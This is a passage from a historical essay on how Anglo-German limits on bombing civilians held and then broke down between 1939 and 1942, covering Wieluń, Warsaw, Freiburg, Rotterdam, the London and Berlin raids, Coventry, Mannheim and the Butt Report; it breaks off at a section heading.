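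Britain did retaliate, but against a target that planners picked because it stood well away from any inhabited area. On the night of 19 March Bomber Command sent fifty aircraft against the German seaplane base at Hörnum, on the island of Sylt. While the attack was still going on, Chamberlain told the Commons that it was retaliation for Scapa Flow, according to the newspaper report *Big R.A.F. Raid*. The next day the air secretary, Sir Kingsley Wood, called it an answer to the German raid on "land bases" in Orkney and did not mention Isbister. Wood also told members that crews had hit the hangars and set the oil tanks on fire (Hansard, 1940). Forty-one crews claimed to have found and bombed the base, but Webster and Frankland report that photographs taken afterwards showed no apparent damage.

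The seaplane base on Sylt was a lawful target whatever the Germans had done in Orkney, so the British attack on it was not strictly a reprisal. The raid went beyond Britain's practice of the previous six months but stayed within its public pledge. Britain announced it as an exchange of one base for another, which gave Berlin no reason to see it as the start of a larger campaign, and Germany did not respond by bombing a British town.

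In September 1939 Hitler had used Polish resistance on the ground as a reason to bomb open towns. Isbister's death gave the British a better pretext to escalate, but they did not use it. The two governments had worded their pledges in much the same way, so the outcome depended on whether each wanted to escalate.

### Wieluń and Warsaw

At 4:40 a.m. on 1 September 1939, German dive-bombers attacked Wieluń, a small Polish town near the border. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection of papers on war and civilians, states that the bombers destroyed 70 per cent of the town. Estimates of the dead range from fewer than 200 to about 1,200. A few hours later, Hitler told the Reichstag that he had ordered his air force to attack only military objectives. Writers who defend the raid say that German intelligence had reported Polish cavalry in the area. Such a report might explain the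 choice of target, but it hardly explains the destruction of most of the town.

The Germans bombed Warsaw from the first day of the war and most heavily at the end of the siege, when they combined massed air attacks with artillery fire. The city surrendered on 27 September. Estimates of the number of civilians killed by the bombing range from 2,500 to 7,000.

Germany argued that Warsaw was a fortress under siege and that German bombers had served only as "vertical artillery". Hitler was still making this argument in November 1942, when he said that he had called on the city five times to surrender and had then done what the rules of war allowed. The argument had some basis in the older law, since Warsaw's garrison was fighting hard. Asher Lee, a wartime British intelligence officer whom Sallagar cites, thought that the Luftwaffe had fought a "model campaign" in support of the army and that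 the civilian deaths were a by-product of attacks on military objectives. But Lee's judgement is hard to reconcile with Ambassador Biddle's report of the attack on Krzemieniec.

Sallagar himself objects that the bombing of Warsaw was unnecessary. The Polish government had left the country a week earlier, and the defenders were cut off and running out of supplies, so they would soon have had to surrender. Hitler was in a hurry to move his forces west and had ordered his commanders to take the city by 30 September. Field Marshal von Manstein recalled that Hitler had wanted to bomb Warsaw earlier in the campaign, but his generals had talked him out of it because it would not help their operations.

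This argument is stronger morally than legally, since the older law did not require a besieger to wait for a garrison to starve. The stronger legal case against Germany is based on Hitler's reply to Roosevelt, in which he accepted that bombing should be limited to military objectives. Under that rule, a garrison's presence in the city did not make the surrounding apartment blocks legitimate targets. The German defence also could not apply to Wieluń, which was not under siege.

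### Poland and the rival explanations

George Quester, an American political scientist, observed in *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* that limits on bombing lasted unexpectedly long after the war began. He is the best-known advocate of the view that fear of retaliation sustained them, with each side sparing the other's cities to protect its own. Other writers stress that Britain's bomber force was weak and had much to gain from delay, or that both sides were courting American opinion. Some point to German air doctrine, which concentrated on supporting the army. Governments may also have held back partly because they thought the rules were right.

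Respect for the rules does not explain Germany's restraint towards Britain and France, because Germany did not show the same restraint towards the Poles. On 22 August 1939, Hitler told his generals that the Luftwaffe's "ruthless employment" would soften up the enemy, and that legality was unimportant.

Concern for American opinion should also have protected the Poles, since Roosevelt's appeal covered them too. The one possible sign that it did is that the Luftwaffe cancelled Operation Wasserkante, a planned concentrated attack on Warsaw by its whole bomber force. The Polish historian Tomasz Szarota attributes the cancellation to bad weather, while the German historian Horst Boog thinks Roosevelt's plea may have contributed. Even if Boog is right, the effect was brief. After the campaign the Germans showed neutral audiences a film of it, *Baptism of Fire*, to impress them with German ruthlessness.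 A government worried about its reputation in America would probably not have done that.

Quester's explanation fits the Polish campaign better, because Poland could do little damage to German cities and Germany therefore had little retaliation to fear. But the doctrine of supporting the army fits just as well, since in September 1939 the German army was advancing in Poland and standing still in the West. Wieluń is slight evidence against the doctrine, because destroying a town of no obvious military value did little to help the army. The rest of the Polish campaign does not show which explanation is right.

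After the Polish campaign, some senior officers thought that German conduct had released Britain from its conditional promise. The government still held back for another seven months, so the reciprocity written into the pledges cannot have been what restrained it.

### The internal documents

On 7 September the Air Ministry's director of plans, Air Commodore John Slessor, examined the case for attacking Germany while most of its forces were busy in Poland. He wrote that attacking civilians as such would "never form part of our policy", but he thought it legitimate to bomb power stations in the Ruhr and oil plants, and warned that Britain might lose more by waiting than it gained. Slessor was setting out one side of the question, and he later advised thinking very hard before starting an air war against industry. Still, his paper is strong evidence that respect for the rules does not explain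 the main British decision, because one of the officers most closely concerned believed the rules permitted a campaign against the Ruhr and the government declined to start one.

The rules seem to have had more influence on how crews carried out the attacks the government allowed. The ban on bombing a populated area in the hope of hitting a military target there was older than the pledges to Roosevelt. A Shepherd Express review of Richard Overy's *The Bombers and the Bombed* dates the military's conclusion that such bombing was "clearly illegal" to August 1939. Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* argues that British thinking about the law of air warfare was mature by then, and that the Air Ministry's internal debate was more nuanced than people usually admit.

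A secret clause kept the orders in force even if the enemy bombed indiscriminately, which would have been unnecessary if their only purpose was to avoid retaliation. Fear of retaliation alone might still have produced the rest of the orders, because killing even a few dockers in Wilhelmshaven could have given Hitler an excuse to bomb Britain. Webster and Frankland call the policy a matter of expediency as much as of morality, which seems about right for the orders to crews but too generous about the role of morality in the decision not to bomb the Ruhr.

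Britain's bomber force was much weaker than Germany's. By the end of September the RAF had 33 bomber squadrons ready for war, with 480 aircraft, against about 1,500 German long-range bombers. Ten of the squadrons were in France with obsolete Battles that could not have reached Germany from England. By Sallagar's count, Britain had only 140 serviceable Whitleys, Hampdens and Wellingtons with crews to fly them when war broke out. Bomber Command also had to take instructors from its front-line squadrons to train the much larger force it hoped to have later, so heavy early losses would have damaged that future force too. In January 1940 its commander, Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, warned that it might lose half the aircraft it sent on a daylight attack on the Ruhr, and that the efficiency of the force might fall by 80 per cent for months.

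British officers wrote about retaliation too, often in the same documents. At an Air Ministry conference on 28 April 1940, the vice-chief of the air staff, Air Marshal Peirse, estimated that Germany could drop four times as much on Britain as Bomber Command could drop on Germany. He thought it foolish to provoke such an attack needlessly when Britain could not promise decisive results. His argument combines the two explanations, since the small size of the British force was the main reason to fear retaliation.

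French objections help separate the fear of retaliation from the wish to conserve bombers. France had almost no bombers to conserve, and any aircraft lost over the Ruhr would have been British. Gamelin nevertheless opposed attacks on German industry because he expected Germany to respond with far more destructive ones. General Vuillemin, who spoke for the French air force, thought French industry much more vulnerable than German. The French also wanted the bombers kept for their armies, but their fear of retaliation is clear in their objections to attacks before the German offensive. That fear is the best support for Quester's explanation. However, Sir Arthur Barratt, who commanded the British air forces in France, told Gamelin he was living in a "fools' paradise" if he thought Germany would spare industry for a moment longer than suited it.

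There is much less evidence that Germany feared British bombers. Sallagar argues that nothing deterred Hitler from destroying British cities, because the Germans could see that Britain had no force capable of an effective offensive. Hitler was not wholly indifferent to the danger, since he wanted the Low Countries partly to protect the Ruhr. But in a memorandum of 9 October 1939 he treated the bombing of Britain as a later step. He wrote that once he had bases in Belgium and the Netherlands, the Luftwaffe's attack on the heart of British resistance "can and will" follow "at the given moment".

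This memorandum also makes it less certain that doctrine explains Germany's restraint. Sallagar finds that strategic bombing played almost no part in Hitler's prewar planning and that he regarded the air force mainly as a help to the army. By October he intended to use it directly against Britain, but he thought the army had to win a victory first to secure the airfields. Either a habit of thinking in terms of land campaigns or a shortage of nearby bases would have led him to the same decision, and the documents do not show which mattered more. British doctrine had long favoured bombing the enemy's industry, so Jeffrey Legro's theory that military culture accounts for wartime restraint fits Germany in these months better than Britain.

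### The timing

British planners had decided long before the spring of 1940 that they would end their restraint mainly in response to a military event. Respect for the rules gave Britain no particular reason to change course that spring. Nor did American opinion, since Britain needed American goodwill more as its position got worse. In October 1939 the chiefs of staff sent the French a paper, approved by the War Cabinet, that proposed saving the bombers for the present but using everything Britain had against the Ruhr if German action against either ally looked likely to be decisive. On 13 April 1940 Bomber Command received a directive with one target list for use if Germany invaded the Low Countries and another for use if it did not. Portal, who had taken over the command that month, leaned towards starting early, but the conference on 28 April decided to wait for a German invasion.

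Weakness and fear of retaliation could each explain this plan. A government saving its bombers will use them when it faces defeat, and one afraid of provoking the enemy has less reason to hold back once the enemy is attacking with full force. Telling the two explanations apart would require a Britain with both a powerful bomber force and exposed cities, which did not exist in 1939.

Opinion at home and abroad affected the conditions Britain set for bombing the Ruhr. The October paper accepted that an attack would kill civilians, "including women and children", and required Germany to have done something first to justify it, such as bombing France or Britain without restriction or causing heavy civilian casualties while invading Belgium. A purely military calculation would not have included that condition. The ministers who insisted on it were probably thinking of Roosevelt, British voters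 and their own consciences. Slessor complained that the Cabinet had "weakened" and feared that it would miss the right moment.

German bombing followed the army's campaigns. German bombers attacked Polish towns during the invasion of Poland but left western towns alone while the army was inactive there. Hitler told his commanders on 27 September that he wanted to invade in the West that autumn, but bad weather, shortages of ammunition and equipment, and reluctant generals led him to postpone the offensive twenty-nine times. These delays explain much of the long restraint that surprised Quester. If the German army had attacked in mid-November, as Hitler first planned, the cities of Western Europe might have had about ten weeks of safety instead of eight months.

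## How restraint broke down, May to December 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France at dawn on 10 May 1940, and Winston Churchill replaced Chamberlain as prime minister that evening. British officers had decided in April to wait for such an invasion before bombing the Ruhr. But German aircraft caused the first heavy bombing casualties in a German town when they bombed Freiburg on the afternoon of the invasion.

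### Freiburg, 10 May

At about half past two that afternoon, nine Heinkel 111 bombers left Landsberg in Bavaria to attack an airfield at Dijon. A lieutenant leading three of the aircraft lost the others in cloud over the Black Forest. He later saw a town with an airfield through a gap in the clouds, mistook it for a French town and attacked. His crews dropped 69 bombs on Freiburg, 25 of which failed to explode. Only ten landed on the airfield, while others hit a barracks, the area around the main station and the edge of the town. The bombs killed 57 people, including 22 children and 11 soldiers.

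In *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, Hoch (1956) reconstructed the flight from witness accounts and a few surviving documents. German lookouts had seen the crosses on the aircraft through binoculars. An unexploded bomb had German factory stamps, and someone had fixed the whistle on its tail with both rivets and screws, a repair that investigators traced to three German airfields. Bombers had taken off from only one of these, Landsberg, that afternoon. The lieutenant's three aircraft had also landed there too early to have flown to Dijon and back.

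Göring was furious at the first report and said the Luftwaffe had disgraced itself. By late evening, when German radio announced that enemy aircraft had bombed Freiburg, he was rubbing his hands. The official news agency called Freiburg an open town with no military installations and threatened that Germany would answer any further planned attack on its population by sending five times as many aircraft against a British or French town. The Luftwaffe dropped its legal proceedings against the crews, and the judge in charge learned that Hitler could no longer retract the story because Germany's reputation was at stake.

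Hoch concludes that officials in Berlin almost certainly knew the truth before the first broadcast. The false report deceived the public and gave Hitler a grievance to use later, but if Hoch is right, it did not mislead the men who decided German bombing policy. Hitler did not carry out the fivefold threat at the time. In speeches that July and December he called Freiburg the start of Britain's unrestricted air war, although German propaganda had at first blamed the French.

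The attack on Freiburg resulted from a navigation error, but in 1947 the state chancellery of Baden announced that Hitler had treacherously ordered it himself. Hoch found that this claim was wrong too.

### The first British raids and Rotterdam

On the night of 10 May, nine British bombers attacked German communications near the border towns of Geldern, Kleve and Wesel. The next night 37 bombers went to attack railways and industry in München Gladbach, west of the Rhine. They killed four people, one of them an Englishwoman who lived there.

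Railways supplying an invading army were military objectives on almost any definition, but bombing them at night was harder to defend. British orders of September 1939 prohibited bombing a populated area to hit a target that the crew could not locate precisely, and few crews could be sure of locating a railway yard in a blacked-out town. People in München Gladbach could not tell what the crews who bombed the town had been aiming at.

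Three days later the Germans bombed Rotterdam. Dutch troops were holding up the German advance in the city, and the Germans had threatened to destroy it unless it surrendered. The two sides were still exchanging messages when the bombers arrived on the afternoon of 14 May. German soldiers fired red flares to call off the attack. Most of one group of aircraft turned back after seeing the flares, but the other group did not, and 57 aircraft in all dropped their bombs. Fire then destroyed much of the city centre.

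The raid killed between 800 and 900 people. TracesOfWar's *Bombardment of Nijmegen, February 22nd, 1944* gives a figure of about 800, and Land's *A Necessary Evil?* (2018) gives more than 800. Newspapers in Allied and neutral countries reported 30,000 dead. Nobody outside the city could check this number, and the bombing of Warsaw had made it easy to believe.

Germany could justify the raid on the same grounds as the bombing of Warsaw, because the Dutch were defending the city. The failed recall suggests that at least some German commanders no longer wanted the attack once negotiations had begun. But the Germans had planned to bomb a populated district to make an army surrender, which Hitler's promise to Roosevelt ruled out, as it had at Warsaw.

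### The War Cabinet decision of 15 May

According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the War Cabinet considered two linked questions on 15 May, largely because of grave warnings from the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud. Ministers refused to send France more fighters, then agreed to bomb military objectives in the Ruhr and elsewhere in Germany east of the Rhine. The French government opposed the bombing because it expected the Germans to retaliate. That night 99 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr.

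Land describes the decision as a direct response to Rotterdam. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a response to the military crisis. The German army had broken through the French lines at Sedan, and most Dutch resistance ended on the day the Cabinet met. Bomber Command also had its April list of Ruhr targets ready. Grey's review summarises the historian Richard Overy's argument that Churchill abandoned restraint "because of the crisis in the Battle of France", not because of German raids on Britain.

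Overy's explanation better accounts for why Britain acted that week, but Rotterdam probably made it easier for ministers to agree. The War Cabinet's 1939 plan for the Ruhr had required a German act to justify it, and ministers who believed the reports from Rotterdam could reasonably think they now had one. They might have thought the same had they known the true figure of 850 dead.

The Cabinet also changed what Bomber Command could attack. In September 1939 Britain had promised to bomb only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word". The new formula, which Sallagar quotes, allowed targets "as closely related as possible to purely military establishments". An oil plant supplying tanks met that test, but a government could make a similar case for a power station or a steelworks. Sallagar calls this the last identifiable firebreak on the British side. He thinks ministers did not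 realise how serious the step was because they believed they could stop the escalation at any time.

The French expected an immedient German reply against their cities and factories, but no such campaign followed. German aircraft were busy supporting the army, and after France surrendered in June Hitler hoped that Britain would accept a settlement. From June German crews raided British ports and towns on a small scale, but the British raids on the Ruhr were not enough to provoke a major offensive against British cities, and nearly four months passed before one began.

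### How British targets moved into the towns

British policy was still *precision bombing*, which means aiming at a particular installation, however accurate the crews are. On 4 June the Air Staff told Charles Portal, the head of Bomber Command, to attack oil plants first, and aircraft factories if crews could not find the plants. If they could see neither, they were to attack any target they could identify, including those that lit themselves up, such as blast furnaces. In the same order, the Air Staff warned Portal not to let night bombing "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action".

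In July the Air Staff listed ten aircraft factories and depots as targets, mostly in thinly populated country, where stray bombs would endanger fewer civilians. Portal objected on 16 July that average crews could find only three of the ten with any certainty by moonlight, and that because the sites were isolated, the many bombs that missed "will hit nothing else of importance". A factory in a town would be easier to find, and the misses would at least cause disruption.

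A commander could follow this reasoning without setting out to kill civilians. If most bombs were going to miss, he had a reason to choose targets with houses around them, so that the misses would still do some damage. Crews could still aim at a military objective, and orders could still prohibit indiscriminate bombing. The Air Staff replied that frightening people was a useful by-product of bombing but could not win the war, and in July it largely kept to its list of targets.

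Germany was choosing similar targets in Britain. Docks, railway junctions and aircraft factories were lawful, or at least arguably lawful, targets under the 1939 pledges, and many stood among their workers' houses. Each government judged its own raids by their intended targets, but judged the enemy's by where the bombs fell.

### London and Berlin

In August the Luftwaffe began an all-out attack on the Royal Air Force, concentrating on airfields and aircraft factories. Hitler had reserved for himself any decision to bomb London or carry out terror raids as reprisals. But on the night of 24 August, some German crews missed their targets and bombed London, destroying homes and killing people.

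British crews had already been bombing targets in German towns for more than three months, and on that same night the Germans attacked Birmingham, Bristol and Liverpool. The Past's *The Battle of Britain* therefore overstates the earlier restraint when it says that Britain and Germany had until then kept a tacit gentleman's agreement not to bomb civilian targets. But neither side had yet deliberately attacked the other's capital, a limit clear enough for both to recognise.

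British ministers could not have known that the bombs had fallen by mistake. Germany did not tell them, and after Rotterdam they would have had little reason to believe it. Churchill wanted to retaliate in kind, and Bomber Command attacked Berlin the next night. The crews were sent to bomb industrial targets but did little damage because of thick cloud. Another raid three nights later killed ten people. The British government regarded this as a limited answer to the bombing of London, while the German press called it a cowardly attack on civilians.

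Hitler replied in a speech in Berlin on 4 September. He claimed to have left British night raids unanswered for three months in the hope that they would stop. If the British dropped two, three or four thousand kilograms of bombs in a night, he said, Germany would drop hundreds of thousands, and if they attacked German cities on a large scale, Germany would erase theirs. On the afternoon of 7 September about 350 German bombers, escorted by some 600 fighters, attacked London. More bombers followed after dark, guided by the fires. The worst damage was in the docks, but bombs also fell on Woolwich Arsenal, Battersea, Paddington and Westminster. About 430 people died. German bombers returned almost every night for the next two months.

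The first bombs on London, the British bombing of Berlin, Hitler's speech and the German raids on London appear to form a chain in which a single navigation error started the bombing of capitals. The *Times Higher Education* review of Overy's *The Bombing War* accepts part of this explanation. It suggests that small and incompetent British raids may have provoked Hitler into starting the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities.

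Sallagar rejects this explanation, calling the Berlin raids a "spurious excuse" that some historians have taken at face value. In his account, Hitler could not risk Operation Sea Lion, the planned invasion of England, while the RAF and the Royal Navy were still able to fight, but he could not cancel it without humiliation. The spectacular destruction of London would distract attention from the cancelled invasion and might even make Britain give up. German air commanders also hoped that attacks on London would force the RAF to commit its remaining fighters.

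Sallagar's case is strong on the scale of the German attack, which was far too large for the raids on Berlin to explain, but weaker on its timing. Hitler had barred attacks on London during the first weeks of the air battle, and he lifted the ban only after bombs had fallen on Berlin. The raids may well have determined when he lifted it, and they gave him a justification to offer the German public. Without them, he would still have had a failing invasion plan and a large bomber force within easy reach of London.

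The British had also misjudged how Hitler would respond. Sallagar argues that they expected him to share their idea of reprisal, which was to answer an attack with one of roughly the same size. Hitler used the word to justify whatever he wanted to do. A small British reprisal therefore gave him an excuse for a much larger one instead of returning the two sides to where they had been.

### Coventry and Mannheim

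Before the main attack on London, Churchill suggested spreading British bombs as widely as possible over German cities. Richard Peirse, the vice-chief of the Air Staff, answered on 5 September that British raids were effective because they were planned and kept to selected targets. Six days later Portal sided with Churchill and proposed naming twenty German towns by radio and bombing one indiscriminately each time the Germans did the same to a British town.

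Portal also offered two alternatives in case the government thought it unwise to announce such a policy. Bomber Command could attack a town like Essen, "the whole of which can for practical purposes be regarded as a military objective". Or it could aim at selected military targets elsewhere, knowing that the normal spread of bombs would devastate the town around them. The three proposals were justified differently, as reprisal, by a broader definition of a military objective, and as foreseeable error, but the results would have been much the same for people living near the targets.

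On 4 October Portal became chief of the Air Staff, and Peirse took over Bomber Command. A draft order of 25 October called for regular attacks on twenty or thirty German towns, chosen by their size and the importance of the "military objectives" in them, but somebody crossed out the word "military". The final order, issued on 30 October, kept oil plants as the first choice when conditions were good. On other nights crews were to start fires in towns with the first bombs, then aim at the fires to stop the fire services from putting them out. This was *area bombing*, in which the target is a built-up district or a whole city.

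Encouraging reports strengthened support for this policy. Agents and neutral travellers claimed that even light raids had badly shaken the Germans, and at the end of October the British representative in Belgrade reported that morale in Berlin was falling daily. Such stories were largely untrue, but they pleased the War Cabinet, which wanted Berlin bombed as often as possible. They made retaliation seem effective, while exaggerated reports of German cruelty made it seem justified.

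On the night of 14 November about 450 German bombers attacked Coventry. The city made aircraft engines, vehicles and machine tools, and many of its factories stood among houses close to the medieval centre. The raid killed 568 people and burned out the cathedral. Germany presented it both as an attack on the arms industry and as a reprisal for a British raid on Munich on 8 November, when Hitler was there to commemorate his failed coup of 1923. The claim about the arms industry had substance. But if the factories were lawful targets, Germany did not need to call the raid a reprisal to justify attacking them. Its doing so suggests that it was also defending the damage to the rest of the city.

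On 16 December, Britain bombed Mannheim in an attack the War Cabinet had approved as retaliation for the raids on Coventry and Southampton. Experienced crews were to start fires in the centre with incendiaries, and the remaining aircraft were to bomb the fires. Many of the 134 aircraft missed, and photographs showed bombs scattered widely rather than concentrated in the middle of the town. The raid killed 34 people, fewer than the accidental German bombing of Freiburg had killed.

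Two weeks before the German raid on Coventry, the Air Staff had ordered its crews to set fire to German towns, so the raid did not cause area bombing. Many people in Britain felt at the time that Coventry justified area bombing, and the raid helped ministers to approve an open act of retaliation against a town centre, using a method that Bomber Command already had permission to use.

### Who broke the restraint first

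In a 1943 White Book, the German government blamed Britain alone for the bombing of civilians and began its list of British attacks with Freiburg. Part of the German case remains even without Freiburg, because Britain did send bombers to targets in German towns in May, months before the main German assault on British cities. J. M. Spaight, the British air lawyer who had advised at The Hague, gladly admitted this in *Bombing Vindicated* (1944), where he presented the decision to bomb Germany as creditable in a chapter called "Our Great Decision". The military writer J. F. C. Fuller later quoted Spaight's admission as if it referred to Freiburg, but Hoch points out that Spaight's book never mentions Freiburg.

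The British argued that Germany had broken its promise by bombing Warsaw and Rotterdam before the first British bomb fell on the Ruhr, and that British crews were in any case aiming at military objectives. Grey reports, however, that Overy dismisses the belief, "firmly rooted in the British public mind", that Hitler began the trend towards indiscriminate bombing. Overy also attributes the civilian deaths at Rotterdam to a Dutch decision to defend the city.

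The Times Higher Education reviewer objects that the Germans had no right to bombard Warsaw or Rotterdam, since both attacks were part of a war of aggression. That is true, but Germany's guilt for the war does not settle whether a particular raid broke the rules for fighting it. If it did, everything the German forces did would have been equally unlawful, and the rules on bombing would have been redundant. More persuasively, the reviewer doubts whether gas and electricity installations close to houses were military targets, and he notes that American reports from Poland described the ruthless destruction of towns from the air.

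Much of the argument comes from people using "first" in different ways. Germany was the first to destroy a town from the air in this war, at Wieluń. Britain sent bombers against targets inside German towns before Germany did the same to Britain, but Germany was the first of the two to bomb a single city night after night. Britain seems to have ordered its crews to burn the centre of a German town before Germany gave such an order against a British one.

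Overy tells Laurence Rees in *Area bombing* that deliberately targeting houses was insupportable under any conception of international law. By that standard, the Mannheim raid was unlawful despite its small death toll, unless Britain could justify it as a reprisal. The first raids on the Ruhr were easier to defend because the crews had military or industrial targets, but those who dropped bombs without finding them probably broke the principles Chamberlain had announced in 1938.

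A raid's effect on the escalation did not always match how unlawful it was. The lawful or nearly lawful raids on the Ruhr did more to open the way to city bombing than many unlawful ones, because they committed Britain to a night offensive that its crews could not carry out accurately. The bombing of London on 24 August was an accident, but it led to the raids on Berlin. Even if the bombing of Rotterdam was a serious breach of the German pledge, it may have had only a limited effect on a British decision that the defeat in France had made likely.

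### Whether an inquiry or a message could have stopped it

A neutral investigator could have established who bombed Freiburg in a few days. The evidence was in the ground and in the log of a German airfield, and British officers had done similar work in Spain. The investigator could also have counted the dead in Rotterdam and reported that the total was in the hundreds. But the investigator would have needed permission to enter Germany from the same people who were hiding the truth about Freiburg. Hitler would have learned nothing new from an inquiry and would have lost a useful story.

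An explanation might have helped more after the bombs fell on London in August, because the British took an error for a deliberate attack. If Germany had sent a message through a neutral government that night, saying that its crews had strayed and that London was still off limits, Churchill would have had a harder decision. But he might have suspected a trick, and the German government, which was threatening to invade, had little wish to apologise. Germany had also bombed several British cities on purpose that night.

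Even a trusted investigator could not have settled the disagreement about factories and docks inside towns, because no agreed rule set how many civilian deaths were acceptable for one damaged dock. He could have reported where the bombs fell and perhaps what the crews had been aiming at. His report would not have prevented a reprisal that a government wanted to carry out for other reasons.

The larger obstacle was that Britain now needed its bombers more than it had in 1939. On 25 May the chiefs of staff, preparing for the fall of France, concluded that Germany might still be defeated by economic pressure, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries. By September the army had no way back to the Continent, and Churchill told his colleagues that only the air force could win the war. Keeping the bombers at home in the first winter had saved them for later, but doing so after June 1940 would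 have meant giving up Britain's main means of attacking Germany.

An agreement to spare only London and Berlin probably had the best chance of being reached. Hitler had kept London off his target list until late August, and British bombers had left Berlin alone while attacking the Ruhr, so both governments were already observing this limit without having discussed it. A promise about two named cities would have been easier to check than one about military objectives. The agreement would not have protected Coventry or Mannheim, and it might not have lasted once Hitler needed a substitute for the invasion of Britain.

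## From factories to cities: accuracy, night flying and area bombing, 1941 to 1945

At the end of 1940 official policy still favoured precision bombing, and Bomber Command could set fire to German town centres only on nights when its crews had little hope of finding an oil plant. Within a year the Air Staff was planning the destruction of forty-three towns. Much of this change came about because crews had trouble finding and hitting precise targets in the dark. They flew at night because German fighters had inflicted heavy losses on them in daylight over the North Sea.

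### Why the bombers flew at night

Before the war the RAF had expected most of its bombers to fly by day, in tight formations whose gunners would protect one another. In the first serious test, on 3 December 1939, twenty-four Wellingtons attacked warships near Heligoland, met German fighters and all returned. On 14 December twelve Wellingtons flew into the same area under low cloud; five did not return and a sixth crashed on landing. Four days later fighters intercepted twenty-two Wellingtons in a cloudless sky, and only ten returned. Webster and Frankland put that loss at no less than ten times what the force could regularly sustain.

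An experimental German radar on the island of Wangerooge had picked up the bombers 113 kilometres away. The fighter pilots attacked from the side, where a Wellington had no guns to fire back, and some opened fire from beyond the range of the British gunners. British officers put much of the blame on crews who had let their formations loosen, but the German pilots thought the British were easy to hit because they had held course and formation so rigidly. Bomber Command went on recommending close formation, but it sent no more Wellingtons on raids of this kind.

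Its Whitley bombers had been scattering leaflets over Germany at night, and between 10 November 1939 and 16 March 1940 they lost nobody to enemy action. Ice and cold were the main dangers. On one flight to Munich the oxygen ran out and some of the crew banged their heads on the floor for relief. Air Commodore Coningham, who commanded the Whitleys, foresaw a "never ending struggle to circumvent the law that we cannot see in the dark". In moonlight his crews could make out a large river from above 12,000 feet, but a small town only from 4,000 to 6,000 feet and a single building only from below about 4,000. Searchlights dazzled anyone flying lower than 12,000 feet, so a crew high enough to avoid the dazzle could not see a factory.

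Losses in the spring of 1940 seemed to settle the choice between day and night bombing in favour of night. Between 9 May and 4 June the heavier bombers flew 1,696 sorties by night and lost 39 aircraft, or 2.3 per cent. Over almost the same period the smaller Blenheims flew 856 sorties by day and lost 56, or 6.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the aircraft and their tasks differed, but the gap was too large for commanders to ignore.

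The other possible solution was to escort the bombers with fighters. In June 1941 Churchill told Portal, by then chief of the Air Staff, that British fighters needed a longer range if daylight bombing was to work. Portal was convinced that a long-range fighter could never hold its own against a short-range one, and Churchill remarked that this closed many doors. American fighters proved Portal wrong less than three years later, but in 1941 Britain had no such aircraft, and its bombers continued to fly at night.

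### The Butt Report

In their oil plan of January 1941, planners assumed that on moonlit nights the average bomb would fall within 300 yards of its aiming point. By April, after disappointing photographs of the oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, they thought the error was closer to 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best conditions. A directive of 9 July, based on the 600-yard figure, sent crews against nine railway targets in and around the Ruhr.

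Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that crews were even getting that close, and he had a civil servant named Butt check. By then some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground during raids. Butt examined more than 600 of these photographs from June and July 1941, used visible landmarks to work out where each had been taken, and compared that position with the crew's report. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target.

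| Aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

A third of the aircraft that set out did not claim to have attacked, so about two in nine of all those sent came within five miles of the target.

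Bomber Command disputed these results. The weather that summer had been bad, and the photographs covered about a tenth of the sorties. Butt pointed out that crews had taken nearly half the pictures when they were not releasing their bombs. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, although Arthur Harris later said they gave them to their best. These were reasonable grounds for doubting the figure of one in three, but even one in two would have been too low for a plan that needed crews to bomb within 600 yards.

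A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 78.5 square miles, so a bomb that falls at random inside it has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of hitting a factory that covers a tenth of a square mile. Only one aircraft in three reached the circle, so the chance drops to about 1 in 2,400 for a bomb from any aircraft that reported an attack. Over the Ruhr, where only one in ten reached it, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000.

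Bombs did not fall quite at random, and those that reached the circle probably bunched somewhat towards the middle, so the true odds were better than this. But accuracy still fell far short of what had been planned. The railway planners had imagined raids by 120 aircraft carrying some 900 high-explosive bombs, about 100 of which would hit the yard. At odds of 1 in 2,400, a raid of that size would on average put less than one bomb on the factory.

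A bomb aimed at a town with a built-up area of ten square miles would be a hundred times more likely to hit its target than one aimed at the factory. The chance would be about 1 in 24, so nearly forty of the same 900 bombs would land in the built-up area. The Air Staff took odds like these as a reason to target the town itself, although under the stricter reading of Article 24, or under Chamberlain's principles of 1938, they were a reason not to bomb a factory in a town at all.

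### The plan for forty-three towns

The case for attacking towns rested on morale as well as inaccuracy. Portal had proposed bombing them in September 1940, long before Butt began studying the bombing photographs. In June 1941 the chiefs of staff wrote that civilian morale was Germany's most vulnerable point. Lord Trenchard, who had led the RAF in the 1920s, argued that 99 per cent of the bombs aimed at ships fell in the sea, while 99 per cent of those aimed at targets in German cities would help to break morale. He was applying to the whole war Portal's earlier argument that bombs that missed their targets could still be useful. Even the July railway directive recommended its targets partly because they were close to workers' districts, where stray bombs would have an "incidental effect on the morale of the industrial population".

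After the Butt Report, Air Ministry planners stopped estimating aiming errors and used German raids on Britain as their measure. At Coventry the Luftwaffe had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 people. The planners calculated that this had cut an "index of activity" in the city by 63 per cent and that recovery had taken thirty-five days. They supposed that six such attacks, a month apart, would put a town beyond recovery. Forty-three German towns held 15 million people, so attacking them all on the Coventry scale required 18,750 tons of bombs on target each month. The planners assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would find the town, so they would need to send 75,000 tons, using 4,000 heavy bombers. Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

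Churchill did not believe Portal's prediction that bombing could win the war. He said that its effects, "both physical and moral", had been greatly exaggerated, and that raids had stiffened the British. He also noted that perfect accuracy would have the same effect as quadrupling the bomber force. Portal answered that the whole war effort was already committed to bombing and that a different strategy would have to start from nothing. Churchill gave way on bomber production but still rejected the prediction, adding that only an unwise man would believe in "any certain method of winning this war". On the night of 7 November, Bomber Command lost 21 of the 169 aircraft it sent to Berlin, and the Cabinet ordered it to save its strength until the spring.

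### The directive of 14 February 1942

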